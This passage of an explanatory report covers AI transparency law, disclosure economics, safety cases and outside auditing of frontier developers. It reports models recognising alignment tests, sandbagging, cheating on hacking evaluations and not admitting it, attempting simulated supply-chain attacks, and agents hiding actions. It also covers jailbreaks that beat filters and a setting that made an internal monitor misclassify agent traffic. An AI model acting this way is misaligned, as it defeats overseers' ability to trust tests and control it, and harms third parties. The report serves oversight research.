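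Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

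### What companies choose to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, measures how much companies publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns a point for each item it discloses clearly enough. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the leading American laboratories scored in the middle. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

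The drop probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores also do not measure whether a model is safe. But people outside the project have noticed a similar decline. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal says that model cards, which document a model's limitations and risks, have become less informative in newer releases.

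### When silence gives a developer away

Low scores would matter less if outsiders could safely assume the worst about anything a company doesn't disclose. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed when that assumption is justified.

Suppose a developer's safety quality is 0, 50 or 100, with equal odds, and only the developer knows which. Customers and regulators treat the developer according to their estimate of its quality, so it wants that estimate to be as high as possible. It can prove its quality for free or say nothing, but it cannot fake the proof.

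If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would estimate each one's quality at the average, 50. The developer at 100 would therefore gain by showing its proof. Outsiders would then know that any silent developer was at 0 or 50 and would lower their estimate to 25, so the developer at 50 would also gain by showing its proof. Only the developer at 0 would stay silent, and outsiders would know every developer's quality without a law requiring disclosure.

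The losses from disclosing can stop this process. Suppose that showing proof takes staff time and gives away secrets, a loss equivalent to 30 points. The developer at 100 still discloses, because it keeps 70 and would get at most 50 by staying silent. The developer at 50 would keep only 20 by disclosing, but gets 25 by staying silent alongside the developer at 0. It therefore stays silent, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

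Expectations can change this result. If outsiders took silence as proof of a 0, the developer at 50 would disclose, since 20 is better than nothing. A shared expectation of disclosure could then partly substitute for a law, although it would fail if the cost of disclosing rose above 50. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) similarly predicts that the voluntary arrangements under which AI companies share information with the US government will probably prove insufficient as transparency becomes more costly, and it recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory disclosure.

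If outsiders cannot check developers' claims and lying carries no penalty, every developer will claim to be at 100. Outsiders then learn nothing from the claims and go back to estimating 50. SB 53 is meant to deter lying by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To enforce the ban, the state has to find out which statements are false.

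The argument also fails if outsiders don't know whether a developer has any evidence to show. Suppose disclosure is again free and checkable, but half of all developers have never tested their models. In a typical group of six, three are untested and average 50, while the other three have tested and found 0, 50 and 100. The tested developers at 50 and 100 disclose, and outsiders estimate the four silent ones at (3 × 50 + 0)/4 = 37.5. A developer that knows its model is unsafe can therefore hide among those that never tested. Arnold and Llerena warn of a related legal problem. If a company has to report only once it assesses a risk, and nothing sets a minimum standard for assessments, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

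### A disclosure that outsiders could use

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. The standard rules relating loss to the scale of training would have suggested a slowdown.

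Because OpenAI had released its measurements as well as its interpretation of them, METR could answer a different question without needing the model or the methods behind the improvement. The result gives governments that had planned around the earlier pace a reason to revise their timetables.

METR's figure still depends on OpenAI having recorded the loss correctly, and outsiders cannot easily repeat a measurement made on a company's own code. A sevenfold change in this rate doesn't mean models are becoming useful or dangerous seven times as fast.

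### Three objections to disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic have found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages. They informed the US government, and said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had restricted access to the findings. Publishing the details could give attackers a method before anyone had replaced the affected systems. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but the public can't check this without the withheld details.

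A company can instead disclose such findings to a few people who can act on them. Independent cryptographers could examine the work, warn the owners of vulnerable systems and publish once repairs were in place. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. SB 53 also lets companies redact their public documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold technical details from the public, but a poor reason to hide how a company tests its models or how quickly it noticed a break-in.

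Companies also worry about trade secrets, because details of training data and methods could save a competitor months of work. But METR learned a great deal from OpenAI's loss record without learning how OpenAI had achieved it, and IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. IBM is a weak example, though, because it isn't competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose.

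Confidential reports to a regulator address the concern about secrets more directly, but a report may then stay with an office that cannot act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because the federal government is better placed to deal with threats to national security. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation.

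The objection that disclosure rewards paperwork is harder to answer. Under SB 53 each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. This gives the company a reason to promise little or to be vague. The problem has already come up. Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. It is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the market leaders.

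The best defence of SB 53 is that it produces evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. Its authors, Singer, Bateman and colleagues, still want California to strengthen its evaluators and obtain enough information about serious incidents. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

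Regulators can also ask for facts that are hard to pad, such as dates, counts and raw measurements. New York's new office can require more information after an incident. For example, it could make companies state how many hours passed between a break-in and its discovery, which an investigator could later check against the logs.

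## Assurance: how a safety claim is justified

A developer that makes a claim such as "this model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon" has to argue for it, using several kinds of evidence that are each inconclusive alone. An investigator with the right logs can establish a past fact, such as how many hours passed between a break-in and its discovery, but logs can't establish the developer's claim because it covers people who haven't tried yet and requests that nobody has thought of.

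### Assurance and the terms around it

People use "assurance" loosely for almost any kind of checking. *Mind the Gap* treats it as an umbrella term that includes assessment, audit and certification. The claim about novices helps distinguish these ideas.

A developer might evaluate a model by giving novices a laboratory planning task, letting half of them use the model, and comparing the plans. This produces a score, but someone still has to justify any conclusion about weapons drawn from it.

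Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true or a commitment has been kept. An outsider could verify that the developer tested the same version it released, or that its biology filter was running last Tuesday. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish this from validation, which means checking whether a system would be safe if it met its requirements. They write that only verification can, even in principle, be perfectly accurate. A filter that blocks every topic on its list would pass verification, but the list might omit a topic that matters.

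Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system or organisation meets a standard. For the novice claim, the standard would have to specify how much help counts as material.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and people can trust a chatbot merely because of its manner. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its aims without unacceptable risk. It calls a system "assured" only once its stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the argument for it. Having good grounds and convincing stakeholders are separate achievements, and a developer could manage either without the other.

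### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It divides this main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

The main claim first needs to be more precise, because "this model" is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to approved organisations by application. The novice claim could therefore be true of Fable but false of the underlying model. A more precise version would say that a person with at most an undergraduate science degree is, when using the public product, at most slightly more likely to make a working weapon than when using textbooks and a search engine. The developer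 would replace "slightly" with a number before testing.

The developer could then argue that the safeguards hardly matter because the model lacks the ability to help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, shows how a developer can become unable to make that argument. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where experts had averaged 0.221. It did poorly on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to significantly help people with basic technical training, and treats it as though it can.

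However, testers who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. A novice might therefore fail at a task that seems within reach based on the scores. Anthropic was right not to rely on such failures, since a later version may make fewer errors.

The remaining argument is that safeguards keep novices from using whatever ability the model has. Anthropic lists real-time filters, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and protection against theft of the model. A developer could build an argument from measures like these as follows.

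| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The filters block requests that would materially help | Tests with dangerous requests written by biologists | A useful request looks harmless, so the testers left it out |
| Novices cannot get round the filters | Attempts by hired attackers and reports from outsiders | A skilled attacker publishes a method that anyone can copy |
| Novices cannot get the model without the filters | Security reviews and checks on approved customers | A thief releases the model, or a customer shares access |
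| What the filters let through adds little to textbooks and search | A trial of novices with and without the product | The volunteers gave up sooner than a determined attacker would |

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, weaken the claim, or record the doubt as unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", meaning no credible new fact would overturn it. They also want reviewers to argue against it before anyone relies on it.

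The published method is the hardest defeater in the table to answer. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A novice may not be able to do several hours of expert work, but can paste in the result once an expert posts it. The claim that novices cannot get around the filters is therefore too strong. The developer could instead claim that it finds and closes published methods before novices have time to complete a weapon, but it would need records of how fast it has done so.

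### What clean tests leave open

Suppose the developer sends 300 dangerous requests to the filtered product and gets no useful answer to any of them. Let p be the true probability that a request succeeds. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

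The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. That is compatible with up to 10,000 failures in a million uses of the same kind. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials can't show that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

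Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. Airliners must meet a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about 115,000 years, or run 1,000 copies at once for over a century.

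Engineers avoid this problem by studying how an aircraft works. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers examine a design and become 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. A manufacturer can therefore use 10,000 hours of failure-free testing to justify confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service, then use experience from that service to justify the next period.

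AI developers can't yet do this, because they don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough to rule out faults. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put as little trust as possible in the model and surround it with simpler systems that check its behaviour. The argument from safeguards is similar, but a filter that can recognise a dangerous biology question usually has to be an AI system too. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several different layers. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same trick fools both, the second filter adds almost nothing.

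The 3/n rule also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Testers must draw trials at random from the ways people will use the system, reproduce the real setting, and correctly judge whether each trial succeeded or failed. Judging results is difficult in biology. Anthropic plans to drop its DNA-screening test, partly because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. The test's automated marking can reject a valid approach and pass one that would produce nothing.

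An adaptive attacker makes the trials unrepresentative. Suppose that one phrasing in 10,000 gets past the filters. Three hundred phrasings chosen at random have a 3% chance of including one that works. An attacker who tries 10,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and will then use it every time. For that attacker, the filters' failure rate rises from 0.01% to nearly 100%, and it rises for others who use the phrasing if the attacker posts it online. Testers can search for weaknesses as an attacker would, but then they learn how long a search takes and can't apply the 3/n rule to the result.

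When a model changes, the condition that the future resemble the past no longer holds. Retraining can alter how the model answers, and a new tool, such as the ability to search scientific databases, can make the same answer more useful. Even the tests behind a single system card may cover several versions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on an earlier version trained without the usual refusals, which could have hidden what the model was able to do. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but Anthropic then has to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the released one.

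### When a model suspects a test

An AI model, unlike an aircraft part, might behave better because an inspector is present. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned on 2 December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reported this result in China.

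The 96% figure doesn't show that the model was convinced it was in a test, that it behaved better as a result, or that it can tell tests from real work. If it considered the possibility of a test just as often while helping ordinary customers, that thought alone wouldn't enable it to behave well only during tests.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from "evaluation invariance", the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A safety case needs invariance, and any level of awareness is acceptable if the model is invariant.

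There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its automated behaviour audit and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

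In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it hasn't considered that it might be in a test. Suppose such a model passes 1,000 trials, but considered the possibility in 96% of them. Only the other 40 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't consider the possibility, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in that condition is about 7%. If the model instead behaves the same whether or not it considers the possibility, all 1,000 trials count and the upper bound is 0.3%. A reader can't determine which bound applies from the 96% figure alone.

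Discarding transcripts in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A more promising approach is to suppress the internal signs of awareness, repeat the test and publish the difference in results.

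Misbehaviour in a test is informative even when the model believes its targets are simulated, because a model that wrongly believes this is dangerous whether or not it means harm. To investigate Mythos 5's attempted supply-chain attack, AISI repeated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

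A developer learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) say that, to their knowledge, no evaluation can guarantee that a model will behave as intended. They compare testing to a background check, which can turn up reasons for distrust but can't prove that someone is trustworthy.

If a model can recognise tests, some evidence for the novice claim is weakened more than the rest. A separate filter blocks or allows a request regardless of what the model suspects, so tests of the filter keep most of their value. Tests of biological ability are more vulnerable because a model that recognised one could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic avoids some of this danger by assuming that Mythos 5.1 has the ability. A developer that argued its model lacked the ability would have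 to show that the model had really tried.

### Residual risk and renewal

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Kapusta and colleagues start from the premise that no system is free of risk, least of all one built on AI. They ask whether the known remaining risks, together with the risk that people have misunderstood them, are tolerable for the system's purpose. Their framework requires developers to decide in advance who will review the assurance case and how the reviewers will accept it, but it doesn't set the tolerable level of risk.

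Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "low, but still not negligible". This is more useful than "safe", though "low" could mean anything from one chance in a hundred to one in a million. A military commander who accepts a residual risk is responsible for the mission that benefits from it, but a company that releases a model to the public accepts the risk on behalf of people who have no say in the decision and may never use the product.

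Acceptance should also expire. Under the defence framework, developers reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and after they identify a risk they may not have anticipated. For the novice claim, a major change might be a newly trained version or a tool that lets the model order laboratory supplies. An unanticipated risk might be a jailbreak that worked on a competitor's filters. The developer would need to recheck only the parts of the case that were affected. After a new jailbreak, it would re-examine the claim that novices can't get round the filters, but not the evidence about theft of the model.

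In 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after several companies and institutes disclosed incidents in hacking evaluations. It cited the incidents and the uncertainty they created as its reason.

Frontier models change too fast for an annual review to do much good. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. To keep up, the company publishes a full risk report from time to time and uses each system card to explain what the new model changes. This saves work, but small changes can add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the new model had not reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a step change in advance.

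### The danger of false confidence

A critic could reply that this structure makes a weak argument look strong. The developer writes the case and wants to release the product, so it has an incentive to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. Readers may also overrate an argument that depends on many well-supported claims. If the four claims in the table are independent and a developer is 95% confident in each, it should be only 81% confident that all four are true.

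Mowshowitz, for example, objected to Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported many results, including that no plan in one exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but Mowshowitz wanted to know what score would have led the company to decide that the model had crossed the threshold. If a developer never specifies this, it can describe any result as falling short.

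Pistillo and Stix offer a remedy, although they wrote it for government agencies that buy AI. The agency writes down the results it expects before the tests, then compares the outcome with those expectations. A developer that did the same in public would find it much harder to move the threshold later, though it might still choose an easy threshold at the start.

The better defence of written cases is that they let critics see which steps to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims. One is that the company has considered the right dangers, an assumption that a less explicit argument could leave unstated. Another part of the argument concludes that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because of the company's alignment tests. The report also acknowledges, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common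 than Anthropic believes. A reader who learns of the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 can therefore identify the step that needs new evidence.

Explicit cases can also expose gaps between specialists. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team testing a robot's software for familiar flaws and a safety board confirming that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether a manipulated camera image could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. If both groups had to support the same claim, that the robot will not injure bystanders, someone would be more likely to notice the missing evidence.

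This defence is convincing only if someone outside the developer reads the case and can demand the missing evidence. A critic who has only the published argument can spot an unsupported assumption, but would need the developer's records to tell whether it ran 300 clean trials or ran 400 and left out the failures. Auditors have begun to grade their confidence by how much access they get, although a grade is less credible if the developer chose and paid the auditor.

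## How outside auditors examine an AI developer

An audit lets outsiders examine a developer's records and other non-public information, which most outside tests of AI models do not. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how such audits could work and what they could detect. They wrote in January that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, but they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels.

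### One audit from start to finish

A developer could say that its biology filter stopped all 300 dangerous requests sent in testing, when it had actually sent 400 and left out a batch of 100 in which eight got useful answers.

The auditors and the developer first agree on the scope. The developer would probably prefer an audit of the filter on its public product, but it may also run an unfiltered version for its own researchers or a special version on a customer's servers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for wrongly drawing a conclusion about a whole company from a sound finding about one part of it. Auditors can make this mistake by examining only the safest product, or by testing settings that the company later changes. Safe parts can also become unsafe in combination, and protecting the public product does not stop a thief from copying the model from an internal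 server. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole company, including its software, computing hardware and decision-making.

Auditors next need a standard to judge the company against, which can be its own safety policy, the law or the industry's best practice. A vague policy is hard to violate, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures.

The auditors then need access to models, documents and staff. For the biology claim, they would ask for the filtered product, the same model with the filter off, the complete test logs and a conversation with the engineers who ran the tests. The company can protect its secrets by requiring the auditors to work on its premises and its laptops, under a confidentiality agreement. Firms negotiating a merger already let small teams read each other's sensitive files in isolated "clean rooms". The auditors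 should also hide their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass them.

Auditors start testing by repeating some of the developer's work. Judging by the full 400 trials, the filter fails about 2% of the time. If auditors sent 150 new requests of the same kind, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and would see three on average. At that failure rate, there is only about a 0.2% chance of running 300 trials without a failure. Two or three failures would therefore give the auditors good reason to search the logs for missing trials.

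The developer sees the findings before anyone else and can correct factual errors. For example, it might explain that the missing batch tested an older filter, and the auditors could check this against the dates in the logs. If the developer refuses to hand over the logs without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

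The full report goes to the board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, which should still state the scope, the level of confidence and the reasoning. If the developer repairs the filter, the auditors test the repair. Their conclusion should come with conditions, such as "valid for this version of the filter", and expire when those conditions no longer hold.

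### Four levels of assurance

How much of this an audit achieves depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it could expose | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an interface, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
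| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's internal data, sample logs, safety cases, and interviews across several teams | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampered monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
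| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably believe the developer about its 300 trials, because auditors at that level take most of what the company says at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would have a fair chance of finding the other 100. If the developer had run those on a system it never mentioned and then deleted the logs, finding them would require an AAL-3 audit, which includes an account of how the company used its computing power. AAL-4 is for readers, such as a rival government, who assume the company will cheat whenever it can.

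Sampling limits what an AAL-2 audit can find, even when nobody lies. If a developer runs 20 internal AI tools and one has a broken monitor, auditors who pick five tools at random will miss it 75% of the time, and they may never see it if the developer picks the five.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, which they define as those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Auditors can already do it, it costs the least, and it is better than relying on a company's word alone. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, because an auditor's mistake is more serious when systems are more capable, and AAL-2 relies much less on what the company says. They suggest that this group might include any company that was within three months of the best system at some point in the past year. They didn't recommend higher levels because,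 in January, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

These recommendations are sensible for catching mistakes, but they offer less protection against a developer that is willing to lie, because neither level could rule out a determined fraud. The labels also combine duration, depth and breadth, and a real audit can be strong on one and weak on another, so a published grade is more useful if the auditor lists what it saw.

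### Outside tests, internal audits and embedded evaluators

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface, much as a customer would use it. These tests are cheap, other evaluators can repeat them, and the developer has to disclose few secrets. They are good for finding out what a model can do, but they provide little evidence about how the company's staff use the model or whether anyone reads the alerts when an internal agent misbehaves.

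Internal auditors are employees who check their colleagues' work, ideally reporting to the board and not to the managers whose work they check. Unlike outside auditors, they can look at almost anything all year round, and no outsider is involved who could leak what they find. But the company pays them, can dismiss them and decides whether to publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself under commercial pressure.

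AI developers do most of the checking themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The teams that run these tests aren't necessarily internal auditors, who would check whether those teams followed the company's policy. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a supplement to internal ones, to be used "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when to use them.

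*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, defines embedded assessments as those that give evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They are meant to combine an employee's view with an outsider's independence. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site in a similar way.

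METR carried out the first of these examinations at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and a test through an interface would almost certainly have missed it.

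The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked on site for six days. They could question staff about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and they asked for more complete records when the first set was inadequate. But they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here.

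### The design of an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues focus on the dangers of a developer's own use of AI, which outsiders find hardest to see. They identify seven questions for developers and evaluators to settle before an evaluation starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; restrictions on those agents; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
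| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | Always present, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
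| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or government | A named senior employee, then the oversight body; eventually government, if other channels fail |

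A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluators a specific reason. It could remove passages from a report because they were sensitive, but not because they were unwelcome, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and report its progress on them.

The paper also addresses developers' worries. Evaluators working on site may overhear things outside their remit and later join a competitor, so the paper suggests escorts, restricted devices and a waiting period before they can change jobs. It is less convincing about bad publicity, for which it suggests, among other things, an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings come out. A company that found something alarming could then leave quietly and look the same as one that had never let evaluators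 in. To prevent this, the public would at least need to know that an assessment had begun.

Chief executives have made different promises about embedded evaluators. As of 21 September, when GovAI published the paper, Dario Amodei had said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedding evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman had committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed general support without making a commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also cites a post by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the calls for embedding. Neither document mentions a promise from Meta, although a Meta model reportedly broke into another company's systems during a test.

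More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology. They want several evaluation organisations inside each company, free to disagree in public and to speak directly to the board. They also want evaluators protected from lawsuits and loss of funding when their findings are unflattering. The letter allows only time-limited redactions for reasons such as security or privacy, which is hard to reconcile with GovAI's exit clause. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Once the company publishes its terms, readers can judge this by comparing them with the letter's conditions.

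### What evaluators do now

Current practice is mostly far from this. AISI often gets models before release and can have their safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's test of whether Astra would attack outside targets during a hacking exercise. Another AI model simulated the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk, and AISI turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks. AISI then published a technical report. The test examined one model carefully but did not cover how OpenAI uses Astra internally.

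The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, also tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. A few such collaborations have included access to a model's written reasoning and internal company documents.

METR and Apollo Research do similar work from outside government. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside companies could start operating beyond their developers' control. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating beyond control on a minimal scale. For the same project, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting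 against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something. Because METR collected known cases, the list cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

METR and Apollo also examined GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reported that METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had previously evaluated. In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, Sol tried to work out what the test measured and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. IAPS argues that METR, Apollo and CAISI still lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

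AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model that cheats, for example by finding the answer key, looks more capable than it is. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and models often failed to admit it afterwards. Auditors therefore have to examine what a model did as well as its score.

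### The Gray Swan tracker

On 1 December the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. It gets new methods of attack from public competitions, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

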